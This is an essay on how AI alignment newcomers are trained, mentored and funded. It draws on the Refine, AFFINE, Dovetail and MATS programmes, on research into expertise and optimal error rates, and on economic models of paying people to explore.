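Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to train people who could find their own lines of research. Adam Shimi ran its programme, Refine, from August to October 2022 with five participants, who received a stipend. He explained his reasons in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought no existing approach was likely to yield a full solution, so he wanted many more. But newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and picked up their ways of seeing the problem. Shimi therefore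 acted as a generalist mentor, who could criticise almost any approach while still pushing the work toward the hard problem.

The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment difficult to study. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and limits of each with Shimi, and tried again. Under the plan, they would call each idea open or closed after discussing it. They would close an idea if it was irrelevant, if it was not a priority, or if they saw no clear way to improve or extend it. The participant would then write it up and start in a new direction. If the idea was still open, the participant would do another round on the questions that the criticism had raised. This suited Shimi's belief that the field advances through "productive mistakes", which are wrong or incomplete approaches that others can build on.

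Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, but Shimi scored the result as zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, written a few weeks after the programme finished. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, though not radically different ones, and a third was still working one out. A fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

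He was pleased with much else. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although some of the five participants already worked in alignment. He also received negative feedback. He blamed the failure on advertising in the usual places, on imperfect selection, and on not teaching a detailed picture of the problem early enough. He would have had the participants start by looking for as many flaws as possible in models of alignment and surveying the state of the art. He had hoped for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and tolerate the hardships of independent research, and he thought each of the five still had to improve in at least one of these respects.

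Shimi did not plan a second cohort because doing it properly would have taken more effort, MATS was already training conceptual researchers, and he thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves them to work out later what concretely needs doing to solve alignment, which is the hardest question. The same objection applies to a mentor who tells a newcomer to find her own way into the central problem.

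A researcher who had discussed Refine with Shimi argued in 2024 that Shimi's standard was too harsh, because even a programme that did everything right would seldom find a new direction, and its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. Another participant in that exchange preferred to judge Refine by whether established researchers thought the five were well on their way to promising directions. Both thought Refine was too short.

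The invented numbers support them. Five people working for ten weeks put in a little under a year in total. If each line of research takes a month and has a 1/25 chance of success, such a group would find nothing slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, and Shimi wanted more than a line that passes both tests. His count of zero is therefore weak evidence that the method was bad, and better evidence that three months is too short to judge the method by its discoveries.

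### AFFINE

The AFFINE seminar, whose organisers were led by Mateusz Bagiński, brought thirty people to a chateau in the Czech countryside from 28 April to 28 May 2026. The organisers did not ask participants to make discoveries. They had budgeted $179,520 for the month in their proposal, and hoped to extend the seminar into a year-long fellowship for about ten participants. They thought it very likely that even those fellows would produce no clearly promising research, because the problem is hard to pin down and there is so little empirical feedback on it.

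AFFINE's call for applicants, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, described a month of study, explanation and debate for about eight hours each weekday. Participants were to choose a topic, read and talk about it until they understood it, and then teach it to someone else. An app let them list the topics they could explain. In a later funding request, the organisers reported holding talks and workshops four days a week and looser, participant-led sessions two days a week.

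The participants went on trying to produce things anyway. In a retrospective published a month afterwards, AFFINE's organisers wrote that telling people nobody will judge their output does not work, because they "will not believe you" and will look for whatever the organisers secretly want. One attendee, commenting on the retrospective, recalled a mandatory session halfway through at which the organisers told everyone to stop because they were focusing far too much on legible output. The organisers say it finally helped to state plainly that they wanted ambitious theory, nothing empirical, and nothing on which anyone could make significant headway in a month.

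The organisers suspended the tractability test, so nobody had to find a line of attack. That probably explains some of the enthusiasm in the retrospective, where participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. The organisers say that the numbers don't matter and that they can't measure the free thinking they were after. The ratings show that people enjoyed the month and felt they had learned a lot, but not whether anyone can now find a line of attack.

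Anyone who goes on to do research will face the tractability test again. Benson-Tilsen had urged funders to pay for the following year too, because learning to approach the real problem probably takes several years with sparse feedback, and the foundations laid during the month might otherwise be wasted. Mayer doubted that the organisers had any model of how to teach the necessary skills. Bagiński replied that the organisers would work hard to teach the skills but did not expect most people to acquire them.

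At the next seminar, scheduled for January, the organisers want to introduce the hard problems from the start, run workshops on building and breaking proposals, and schedule fewer activities. They also want each participant to have a specific mentor to turn to. They had relied mainly on peers because good mentors are scarce and because they believe close mentoring discourages initiative, so their wish to add mentors suggests that peer support was not quite enough.

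### Knowing when to stop

Someone who will never find a way in is likely to go a year without results, but so could easily someone who would have found one a few months later. Suppose a newcomer tries one line of research a month, and thinks it equally likely that each has a 4 per cent or a 16 per cent chance of success. After six months without a success, the odds are a little over two to one that her chance is the lower one, and after twelve they are about five to one. If she plans to quit after six such months, she has a 35 per cent chance of quitting even if she is well suited to the work. Waiting for twelve cuts that to 12 per cent, but means spending another half-year on the work if she is not.

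A real newcomer knows less than this. She has no reliable figure for how often people like her succeed. She may not know whether a given month was empty, since she usually relies on her mentor to say whether a line of work was relevant. If he also believes that people flinch from hard problems and invent reasons afterwards, as Wentworth's Carol does, she may distrust her best reasons for leaving.

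Gillen knew the danger of staying too long. He told Bird Concept and colleagues that he judges whether to stay mostly by how excited he remains about the value of the research after arguing with people who disagree, or imagining how it looks to outsiders. Excitement is a poor guide by itself, since an enthusiast may be slower than others to notice that she is getting nowhere. The easier practice problems he had planned, such as toy cases of self-reference, are a better guide because they can yield an answer within weeks.

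A fixed time limit does not depend on the student's mood, but she has to keep to it, and Lucassen overran his own by two months. At Refine, the decision to close an idea was easier to enforce because someone else took part in it. The decision applied only to the idea, so a participant could fail several times without having to decide whether to leave the field. With either method, people may abandon good ideas too early. Mayer thinks the work depends on examining a problem from different angles, with no obvious next step, until the researcher makes progress. A sensible compromise might be to set the deadline for a concrete check. The student would have to work through one small example within, say, two weeks, and she and her mentor would then use it to decide whether to go on.

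Small examples are also the most promising way to make a failed line of research informative. Gillen's main bottleneck was making his ideas concrete. Problems usually felt small and easy to patch until he built a tiny version and tried. The model had to be simple enough to work through on paper but still capture the intuition that had prompted it, and he thought a larger stock of toy models would have helped. In the illustrative calculation, a newcomer who could test a line in a week instead of a month would wait about 25 weeks for a success and run a 12 per cent risk of a year without one, the same improvement as doubling both of her chances. The gain is smaller if the toy model leaves out whatever made the problem hard, as it did for the student who assumed away sensor tampering.

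A mentor would catch that mistake sooner with frequent short meetings. A student who takes a wrong turn at a random moment loses three weeks on average if her mentor comes every six weeks, and half a week if they meet weekly. But weekly meetings are more work for the mentor, which is why Soares declined them. Fellow students can do some of the checking, as at AFFINE. They can tell her that her example doesn't work, but they are often no better than she is at judging whether it matters.

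## Which research skills go unpractised

A newcomer who drops one line of research a month starts twelve projects in a year and gets plenty of practice at choosing a question and finding out what is wrong with it. Most other research skills are needed later in a project, once the question is definite enough to answer.

### What a finished project exercises

In the probe study, the student first has to set the scope by picking a model and a set of sentences, deciding what score would count as a positive result, and leaving out enough to finish by the end of the summer. Newcomers often need help with this. Pivotal (2026), a nine-week fellowship in London, gives each fellow a weekly meeting with a research manager as well as a mentor, and the manager helps with scoping and with whatever is blocking the work. The student then has to run the experiment, which means getting the code to work and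 keeping a record of what she tried. In a mathematical project, she would have to prove the dull cases as well as the interesting one.

When she gets a result, she has to doubt it. A probe that scores 95 per cent may only have learned that the true sentences in her set are shorter than the false ones, and she will find out only if she thinks to test it on sentences of equal length. Kwa learned a similar lesson from the Go program that turned out to be playing in a corner. She has to read the literature at the start to see whether somebody has already done the study, and again at the end to say how her result differs. When she writes up the result, she has to decide how strong a claim the evidence supports, and a reviewer may then ask for the control she forgot. If she works with a partner, she also has to divide the work and explain half-finished pieces of it.

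A researcher who abandons a project practises only the skills needed up to that point. Reading and collaboration can happen at any stage, so they are mostly left out of the table.

| Where the project stops | What she has practised | What she has not practised |
|---|---|---|
| Before she has a definite question | Criticising ideas | Scoping and everything after it |
| Partway through the experiment or proof | Scoping, some technical work | Checking a result, writing up, answering reviewers |
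| With a result in her own notes | Finishing the technical work, perhaps checking it | Comparing it with earlier work, writing up, answering reviewers |
| With a write-up that no outsider reviews | Everything up to the write-up | Answering reviewers |

Most of the MIRI team's directions stopped at the stages in the first two rows, and the secrecy rules would have made the last stage difficult even for a direction that worked. A student whose probe can't tell true sentences from false ones gets further, because she still has a negative result to check, explain and defend. Failure tends to come later on a tractable problem than on a central one, at the end of the project rather than near the beginning, so by then she has used most of the skills.

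How much a junior researcher loses by missing this practice depends on what she could already do. Someone with a doctorate has usually been through the whole research cycle at least once, which may be partly why Wentworth prefers to recruit physicists. Tractable projects don't guarantee the practice either. If a mentor supplies the question, code and data, his student may publish a paper without ever having set a project's scope.

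### When experience improves judgment

Researchers also acquire taste, an intuitive sense of which ideas will work and which results look wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that such intuitions are often flawed, while Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuitions were excellent.

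They treat skilled intuition as recognition. A neonatal nurse senses that an infant has an infection before the blood test confirms it because she has seen the signs before, even if she can't list them. Such intuition requires an environment regular enough for the signs to be informative, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Firefighting and nursing largely meet these conditions. Long-range political forecasting does not, and highly educated, experienced experts did no better at it than newspaper readers. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus that expertise emerges only under such conditions.

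A student training a probe is in a fairly good position to learn. She guesses that one layer of the model will work better than another, runs the comparison, and may have the answer by evening. After a few hundred guesses, she should guess better. A student looking for a definition of honest reporting makes far fewer guesses, and when one fails she often can't tell why.

Some kinds of conceptual work do build expertise. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists mathematicians and physicists among the professionals who develop it. A student working on a well-posed lemma can find the gap in her proof the same afternoon. She lacks good feedback mainly when she is still trying to turn a vague question into a definite one, which is how newcomers to the central problems spend most of their time.

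Neither student gets feedback on whether her problem matters to the safety of very capable AI, because nobody has built the systems needed to test that. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and can't tell which are which. An auditor may be expert on accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. A researcher who has written twenty good papers on probes may be as confident about which problems are important as she is about probes, but her papers are hardly any evidence that she is right about importance. A mentor's confidence that her papers miss the hard part is also weak evidence, since Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

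The feedback a mentor gets on his own judgment may even mislead him. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A mentor who rejects projects runs a milder version of this risk. If his students drop every project he calls hopeless, none of those projects can succeed, so he never finds out if he was wrong about one.

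Kahneman and Klein wrote about quick judgments in jobs where similar cases recur. A researcher can also work slowly and check each step, and some problems have no precedent to recognise. Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore apply more to how a newcomer acquires taste than to whether she can solve a particular problem.

### An optimal error rate for simple tasks

Feedback helps little when a task is so hard that the learner always fails. *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) works out how often a learner should fail in one simple setting. The learner sorts items into two classes, for example by judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Each item has a true strength of evidence, Δ, which is large when most of the dots move together and close to zero when hardly any do. The learner perceives Δ plus random noise drawn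 from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and makes a mistake when the noise pushes the total to the wrong side of zero.

Skill in this model is precision, β = 1/σ. The error rate is F(−βΔ), where F(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The learner improves by gradient descent, which means adjusting itself in small steps in whatever direction reduces its errors, and it moves faster where a small gain in precision removes more errors. The size of that effect is

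Δ · p(βΔ),

where p is the height of the standard bell curve. On a very easy item p(βΔ) is close to zero, because the learner almost never gets such an item wrong and has nothing to correct. On a very hard item Δ itself is close to zero, and the learner is guessing however precise it is. The product is largest when βΔ = 1, which is when the evidence equals one standard deviation of the noise. The error rate there is F(−1), or about 15.87 per cent. As the learner improves, the items have to get harder to keep it at that rate, but the best rate stays the same.

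Wilson and colleagues confirmed the figure in simulations of two artificial neural networks, one of which classified handwritten digits, and of a model of how monkeys learn the moving-dots task. They did not test human learners. They also showed that the figure depends on their assumptions. With two other kinds of noise, the best error rate rises to about 18 or 25 per cent. A learner that remembers every example perfectly and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule has no best rate, because it reaches the same beliefs whatever order the examples come in.

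A mentor can't use the figure to decide how often a student's projects should fail. In the model, a learner that is right half the time is guessing between two classes and learns nothing, but a researcher whose projects work half the time is doing very well. Kwa thought a learner should reach at least that rate. The simulated learners also had a thousand or more trials and found out after each one whether they had been right. A student may finish four projects in a year, and when one fails, nobody can give her the correct answer. The model also counts every mistake equally, while in research one success can make up for a long run of failures.

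Others have applied the number more broadly anyway. *A Functional Contextualist Approach to Mastery Learning in Vocational Education and Training* gives a failure rate of about 15 per cent as optimal for progressive learning, without mentioning the dot and digit tasks. *A Precision Computational Framework for sLORETA Neurofeedback in Mild Cognitive Impairment* subtracts another 15 points from 85 to get a "70% rule" for patients. A mentor can reasonably take from the model the idea behind it, which many teachers already hold, that a learner gains little from a task when being somewhat better at it would not change the outcome. A student who has spent six months on the central problem without finding a definite question may be in that position.

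### What the central problems teach instead

Defenders of steering can answer that this list of skills comes from ordinary science, and that the central problems train others. A student who works on them learns to turn a vague question into a precise one, the skill Soares was trying to teach as deconfusion. She also learns to see why a proposal fails and to build small models like Gillen's. The probe study gives little practice in any of these, since somebody has already decided what a probe is and what counts as a good score. A student could do five such studies and still not know how to approach a question like "what does it mean for a system to be honest?"

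Gillen's account of his summer is reasonable evidence that people practise these skills on central problems. But if a student can also practise them on easier material, she can learn them without a year of abandoned projects.

Finding flaws looks like the easiest of the three skills to practise on other material. A mentor can give a junior researcher old alignment proposals in which others have already found a fatal flaw, let her look for it, and then show her the published objection. This gives her quick, clear feedback, which she lacks when she critiques a new proposal. Building small models is nearly as easy to practise, since almost any theorem has a smallest interesting case, and she can check whether her version keeps the feature that makes the theorem hard.

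Deconfusion is harder to practise this way. A mentor could ask a student to define "a procedure that a person could carry out mechanically" and then compare her attempt with Alan Turing's 1936 definition. But she has probably heard of Turing machines, and even if she hasn't, she can infer from being set the question that a good answer exists. On a central problem she wouldn't know that, and part of the skill is deciding whether to continue anyway. The MIRI team's exercise on free will had another problem: Kwa did not feel confused enough about it to want to continue. Easier material can probably teach a student to test a definition against cases and repair it, but it's less likely to teach her to notice that she is confused.

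Practice on one kind of problem may also not help with another. In a laboratory study, *No Evidence of Transfer of Learning Between Problem-Solving Tasks*, people learned to find shorter solutions to puzzles under the rules they had trained on, but the study found no evidence that this helped them with puzzles under different rules. A failure to find transfer doesn't prove that there was none, and abstract puzzles are very different from research, so the study doesn't settle whether research skills carry over to later work on central problems. Still, a mentor who sets easier exercises should choose ones that closely resemble the eventual problem.

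### The Dovetail fellowship

Alex Altair's Dovetail fellowship comes close to testing this, because it gives newcomers bounded pieces of agent foundations to work on. Altair, an independent researcher, advertised the first round in September 2024 with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk. The advertisement, *Work with me on agent foundations: independent fellowship*, offered $25 an hour for about 20 hours a week over three months. Possible projects included extending a particular theorem in information theory from one time step to several, or reviewing when two standard ways of describing an agent's preferences are compatible.

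Altair matched people to problems during the application. After a short conversation, a promising applicant had an hour-long interview to come up with possible projects together with the interviewer. The applicant then spent four to eight hours reading and writing a proposal, for which Altair paid $200, and they discussed it in another interview. This process tested the applicant's ability to scope a project before the fellowship began and gave Altair a sample of their work. The newcomers at MIRI started with an aim that most of them could not yet have broken into parts.

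According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, 14 people applied. Altair interviewed four, accepted three, and added one person from an earlier project. He turned away applicants who had little interest in agent foundations or in his part of it, whose mathematics was too weak, or who were too advanced for him to help.

The four fellows worked about 1,000 hours between them, roughly half a year for one full-time person. They published four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two posts setting out ideas they had not yet formalised. They produced no papers, and Altair thought they had nothing yet that deserved one. He also thought three months is generally too short for useful progress in agent foundations, but he partly blamed his own lack of skill, since he could think of researchers who had managed comparable results in that time.

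Explanations of papers are useful training despite their modest status. Altair encourages fellows to write them because a person who tries to explain a paper soon finds out which parts she doesn't understand. Writing an explanation gives practice in reading and writing up, and a newcomer can finish one even if she has no ideas of her own. Altair acknowledges that this may take time away from producing new results.

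Collaboration went less well. Altair had let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, so there were four separate projects, and he could not keep up with the technical side of all of them. The fellows did arrange to read papers and textbooks together. He later thought some of them would have been just as happy on a shared problem, and he wished he had asked them to present their work to each other after a few weeks.

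He listed improvement in the fellows' research skills as a possible, less visible outcome, but did not try to assess it. He reported that newcomers take about three months to get up to speed, which was the length of the programme, and that writing skill is largely independent of research skill. The anonymous feedback he received was almost entirely positive, but he was unsure of his own ability because he had worked for three years without producing a result. He had also seen other people keep attracting funding and collaborators while, in his opinion, making poor use of them. He extended the fellowship by several months, hoping that people who now knew the background would get further.

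Dovetail (2025) funded its next round with a grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, and added a second leader, Alfred Harwood. The fellowship lasted ten weeks, with extensions to a total of one year for some fellows, and required a write-up at the end. According to the advertisement, fellows would need about six weeks to get up to speed, half of Altair's earlier estimate, which would leave four of the ten weeks for research. The advertisement also describes almost all the project ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that a fellow first has to translate them into a suitable formalism. This translation is deconfusion on a small scale, and one listed project, formalising the claim that human values are fragile, would need a lot of it.

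Another project was to adapt a theorem from *General agents contain world models* (2025). The theorem replaces the vague question of whether an agent "has a model of the world" with the precise question of whether an observer could reconstruct the agent's environment just by giving it goals and watching what it does. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some probability that the observer wants to know. She offers the agent a choice of two goals. It can pull the left lever first and then try to have the door open at most k times in the next n presses, or pull the right lever first and then try for more than k. A capable agent pulls the lever for the goal it is more likely to achieve. She repeats the offer with different values of k. The value at which the agent changes levers, divided by n, is close to the probability she wanted.

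The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. The method fails if the agent sometimes chooses its lever at random, because a single choice no longer shows which goal it favours. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. It showed that an agent can't randomise freely if it does nearly as well as possible. For instance, an agent that falls at most 10 per cent short of the best achievable success rate must pull the lever for the likelier goal more than half the time once that goal's chance exceeds about 56 per cent. The observer can therefore look at which lever the agent pulls more often. The paper also proved a version that requires the agent to be good at far fewer goals.

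Santiago Cifuentes joined Dovetail in November 2025. He presented the result at the end of January, in the series *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, and dated his preprint 4 February. By June, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), another group's paper on world models for AI agents, had cited it. So one fellow went through most of the stages in the table in about three months by working on a bounded problem in agent foundations.

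Cifuentes didn't have to do the hardest part of the deconfusion, though, because the 2025 paper had already decided what "containing a world model" should mean. His task was to find where its proof relied on an assumption and get by without it. He has said that he would also like to find a more general definition of a world model, which would exercise the skill this task left out. Dovetail also expects its fellows to arrive ready for graduate-level mathematics, so the preprint may reflect skills he already had more than what the fellowship taught him.

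A mentor can let newcomers practise the later stages of research before they have found a problem of their own. *Understanding trust project update* describes a theory project with four mentees in spring 2025. Two of them became co-authors of a paper that the mentor had drafted the year before, so they missed the early stage of the work, which newcomers to a central problem practise most.

The accounts of MIRI, Refine, AFFINE and Dovetail do not compare their participants' skills with those of similar newcomers who worked on the other kind of problem. A fair comparison would have to assign people at random, because those who choose the central problems differ from those who don't, and Altair selected his fellows partly for their commitment to the subject. It would also have to test both running clean experiments and finding flaws in alignment proposals, since a test of only one skill would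 favour the group that had practised it.

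## How fellowships and funders treat work without publishable results

After three months on a central problem, a newcomer usually has to ask for money to continue. Reviewers compare her with many other applicants. Most reviewers have not followed her work, so if she has only notes to show, they have to guess why.

### From fellowship to extension, grant and job

A common route into alignment research starts with a fellowship of a few months. Some fellows continue into a funded extension and then look for a grant or a job. MATS, one such fellowship, which several members of the MIRI team had attended, has described what it asks for at each step.

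The main MATS programme lasted ten weeks in early 2024. Fifty fellows applied for the extension, and MATS accepted 36. It looked for an endorsement from the fellow's mentor, a research plan that alumni and contractors rated highly, and independent funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). None of these required a paper. Almost all of those who continued said that they had only begun to build momentum in the ten weeks and were far from publishable results. A fellow with only notes on a central problem could therefore be accepted, especially if the mentor who had steered her there was willing to endorse her.

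Fellows are expected to finish something during the MATS extension, and many called it the only stage at which they produced legible work. In its retrospective, MATS concluded that it should keep encouraging publication and that many fellows would benefit from planning their projects around conference deadlines. The deadline for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, was 22 May, about seven weeks after the extension began. A student looking for a definition of honest reporting can't plan for a date like that the way a student training a probe can. About three-quarters of the extension fellows published something, counting forum posts and codebases as well as papers.

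The extension has since become longer. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a funded extension of 6 to 12 months for fellows who show "strong research potential", and about 80 per cent of those who applied in recent cohorts got in. Some other fellows may have chosen not to apply because they had little to show. For those who get in, a year gives a slow project a much better chance than four months did.

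Published work also helps newcomers get into a fellowship and find a job afterwards. MATS advises prospective applicants to publish posts and research findings so that they have a track record and strong references. Its mentors from Anthropic tell applicants that fellows often receive funding after the programme to finish their projects, and MATS says this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Employers, who are very selective, then look at the same record.

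### What MATS's own figures show

MATS (2026) is an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May, of five cohorts of applications. Somebody working for or with MATS evidently wrote it, since it draws on MATS's internal data and recommends changes to the next round. For the summer 2026 programme, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers.

MATS used language models to grade each application to its empirical track against set criteria. Research skills made up half the score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS also multiplied the research-skills score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the projects she wanted. Someone who had spent a year on agent foundations and then applied for an empirical project could lose up to 40 per cent of her research-skills score, however good her earlier work was.

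For two earlier cohorts, central reviewers had scored each applicant's publication record. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that this score predicted later publication better than any other. Given one fellow who had published and one who hadn't, a statistical model using the whole application could tell which was which about three times in four. The model would probably do worse on new fellows, because MATS tested it on the small groups it was fitted to. The publication score also helped to predict how mentors rated fellows during the programme, and the analysis recommends keeping it. A newcomer whose first year left nothing to publish therefore starts her next application at a disadvantage, and selectors have some evidence to support scoring her lower.

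The same analysis counts the fellows who have published since the programme. It lists each fellow once, under the last phase she attended, so the first column below covers only fellows who did not go on to an extension.

| MATS programme | Published, main programme only | Published, continued to extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
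| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | not listed |

The extension may not have caused the difference between the columns, because mentors, reviewers and funders had picked the people in the second column, who also had more months of support. The rows are hard to compare too, because fellows from the sixth programme had about two years to publish and those from the ninth had about six months. Some people may also be missing, since the count includes 25 people from the fifth extension and 36 took part. Still, only two of the 33 people from the sixth extension had published nothing, so a fellow who stayed with a central problem for that long without publishing would have stood out.

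MATS does not divide these counts between theory and empirical work, so we can't tell from them whether theory fellows publish less. Only the admissions figures are split this way. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 36 of 687 applicants to the theory track received offers (5.2 per cent), compared with 107 of 1,683 on the empirical track (6.4 per cent). Applicants could choose several tracks and were counted under each, so some of the 36 may have been offered empirical projects. Theory is also a much wider category than the central problems.

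In three cohorts, applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, predicted who got into MATS but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because the people who got in had mostly done well on the test, so their scores varied little. The analysis still recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Publication record predicted the ratings better, but even when MATS combined everything in the application, it could account for only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

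### Alice and Bob

Selection of this kind could shape the whole field without anyone intending it to. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth offers a simpler explanation than the flinch and considers it the more important of the two. In his example, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees, and each gets a place at MATS or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), while Bob works on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge between them.

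Alice comes to understand much better why ELK is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. In another version, Alice continues until she burns out, or until her funders correctly notice that she has produced nothing and stop paying her. Anyone can see that Bob is getting results, though it is hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive. If the same thing happens to hundreds of people, most of those who remain in the field will be working on things like Bob's.

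Nobody in this story is foolish, dishonest or afraid of hard problems, so it is easier to accept than the idea that researchers flinch from them. Wentworth also points out that the same thing would happen even if Bob had chosen the right problem. The story explains how a field could neglect its central problems, but a field that had sensibly dropped some hopeless ones would look the same.

A more patient funder would have limited influence, since in the main version Alice leaves because of her own judgment and her funding plays no part. A longer grant would keep her only if she believed another year might go better than the first few months.

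### How much a funder learns from silence

Part of the funder's difficulty is that a short period without results is weak evidence about a researcher's ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong researchers on a central problem produce an average of 0.5 legible results a year, and weak researchers 0.1. If results arrive at random, the chance of having none after t years is e^(−0.5t) for a strong researcher and e^(−0.1t) for a weak one. A funder who sees nothing after t years should multiply the odds that the researcher is strong by the ratio of the two, e^(−0.4t). This factor is 0.90 after three months and 0.30 after three years.

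Suppose also that strong researchers have an 80 per cent chance of finishing a certain tractable project within three months, and weak ones have a 40 per cent chance. If someone hasn't finished by then, the factor is 20/60, or 0.33. The table gives the probability that the researcher is strong after each outcome, for a funder who started at 50 per cent.

| What the funder sees | Odds of "strong" multiplied by | Chance of "strong" |
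|---|---|---|
| Central problem, nothing after 3 months | 0.90 | 48% |
| Central problem, nothing after 3 years | 0.30 | 23% |
| Tractable project, nothing after 3 months | 0.33 | 25% |
| Central problem, a result within 3 months | 4.8 | 83% |
| Tractable project, a result within 3 months | 2 | 67% |

On these numbers, a funder learns as much from three months without a result on the tractable project as from 33 on the central problem, so it would be a mistake to treat a lack of results the same way on both. Suppose a funder supports fifty equally strong researchers on each and renews only the grants that produce a result within three months. He will keep forty of the researchers on tractable projects and about six of those on the central problem. This is the same outcome as in the case of Alice and Bob, with no difference in ability between them.

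Given the same numbers, a funder might prefer not to wait. After three years, 78 per cent of the strong researchers on the central problem and 26 per cent of the weak ones will have produced something. That sorts them somewhat better than three months on the tractable project does, but it takes twelve times as long. At $4,800 a month, the stipend MATS paid its fellows in summer 2023, three months cost $14,400 and three years cost $172,800.

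All of this assumes that the funder knows the two rates, which nobody does. The real rate on a central problem could be so low for everyone that even ten years without a result would be little evidence about a person's ability. But if many able people have worked on the problem and none has produced anything, a funder has reason to think that the next one won't either.

### Paying people to explore

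Economists have studied a version of this problem. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asked how an employer should pay someone to try an unproven method if he can see only whether she succeeds, and can't see which method she used. His model has two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success p₁, or try a new method with an unknown chance p₂. At first the new method is the worse bet, but a single success with it would make it the better one:

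E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ | success].

A worker who explores tries the new method first. She keeps to it if it succeeds and goes back to the conventional method if it fails. Leaving aside how to pay her, exploring is worthwhile when

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁g/(1 + g), where g = E[p₂ | success] − p₁.

The term after the minus sign is how much first-period success it is worth giving up to learn about the new method. In an invented example, the conventional method works half the time. The new one has a 40 per cent chance of being a good method, which works nine times in ten, and is otherwise a bad one, which works one time in ten. Its first trial has a 42 per cent chance of success, which is above the formula's threshold of 39 per cent, so exploring is worthwhile. Exploring produces an average of 1.04 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 for the conventional method.

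The employer doesn't know whether the worker explored, but some outcomes are better evidence of it than others.

| Outcome over two periods | Chance if she used the conventional method | Chance if she explored |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 25% | 33% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 9% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 29% |
| Two failures | 25% | 29% |

In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing to someone who succeeds and then fails, because that outcome strongly suggests that she played safe. It pays for success in the second period, whatever happened in the first. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for the early failure, so that someone who fails twice earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. In *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), Manso gives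 tenure as a real example of this kind of protection.

An employer who can commit to only one period at a time can't reproduce this contract. If he pays for early success, the worker has reason to use the conventional method, and if he pays for early failure, she can earn the money by doing nothing. Manso shows that when exploring takes enough effort relative to the conventional method, the worker won't explore under any series of short contracts. A run of three-month grants, each renewed based on its own results, is close to this case. Threatening to end the contract after a failure discourages idleness but also pushes people toward the conventional method.

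Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested how pay schemes affect innovation in a laboratory experiment. They paid one group a fixed wage, a second a share of its profits throughout, and a third a share of its profits from the second half only. The third group innovated more and performed better than the other two. Its members lost no pay by failing early and still earned more by succeeding later. A grant that arrives whatever the researcher does is more like the fixed wage, so the experiment gives little support for tolerating early failure without also rewarding later success.

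The model fits central problems less well in two other respects. Manso found that timely feedback is essential for encouraging exploration, and the worker in his model knows at the end of each period whether she has succeeded. A researcher looking for a definition of honest reporting often doesn't know whether she has succeeded, and her funder can't tell her. The worker in the model also gives up the new method after one failure, so the contract protects someone who tries something, learns that it doesn't work and changes course. Defenders of the central problems want much more than that, since they hope the researcher will persist.

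In Manso's model, every success is also worth the same, whichever method produced it. Defenders of steering believe that progress on a central problem is worth far more than an ordinary paper, which would justify exploring even when success is much less likely. Researchers can add that belief to the model as an assumption, but they can't use the model to test it.

### The study of medical researchers

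The best-known evidence from real scientists comes from American medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity that tolerates early failure, with scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder. NIH grants last three to five years, have more specific aims, and stop at once if the agency does not renew them.

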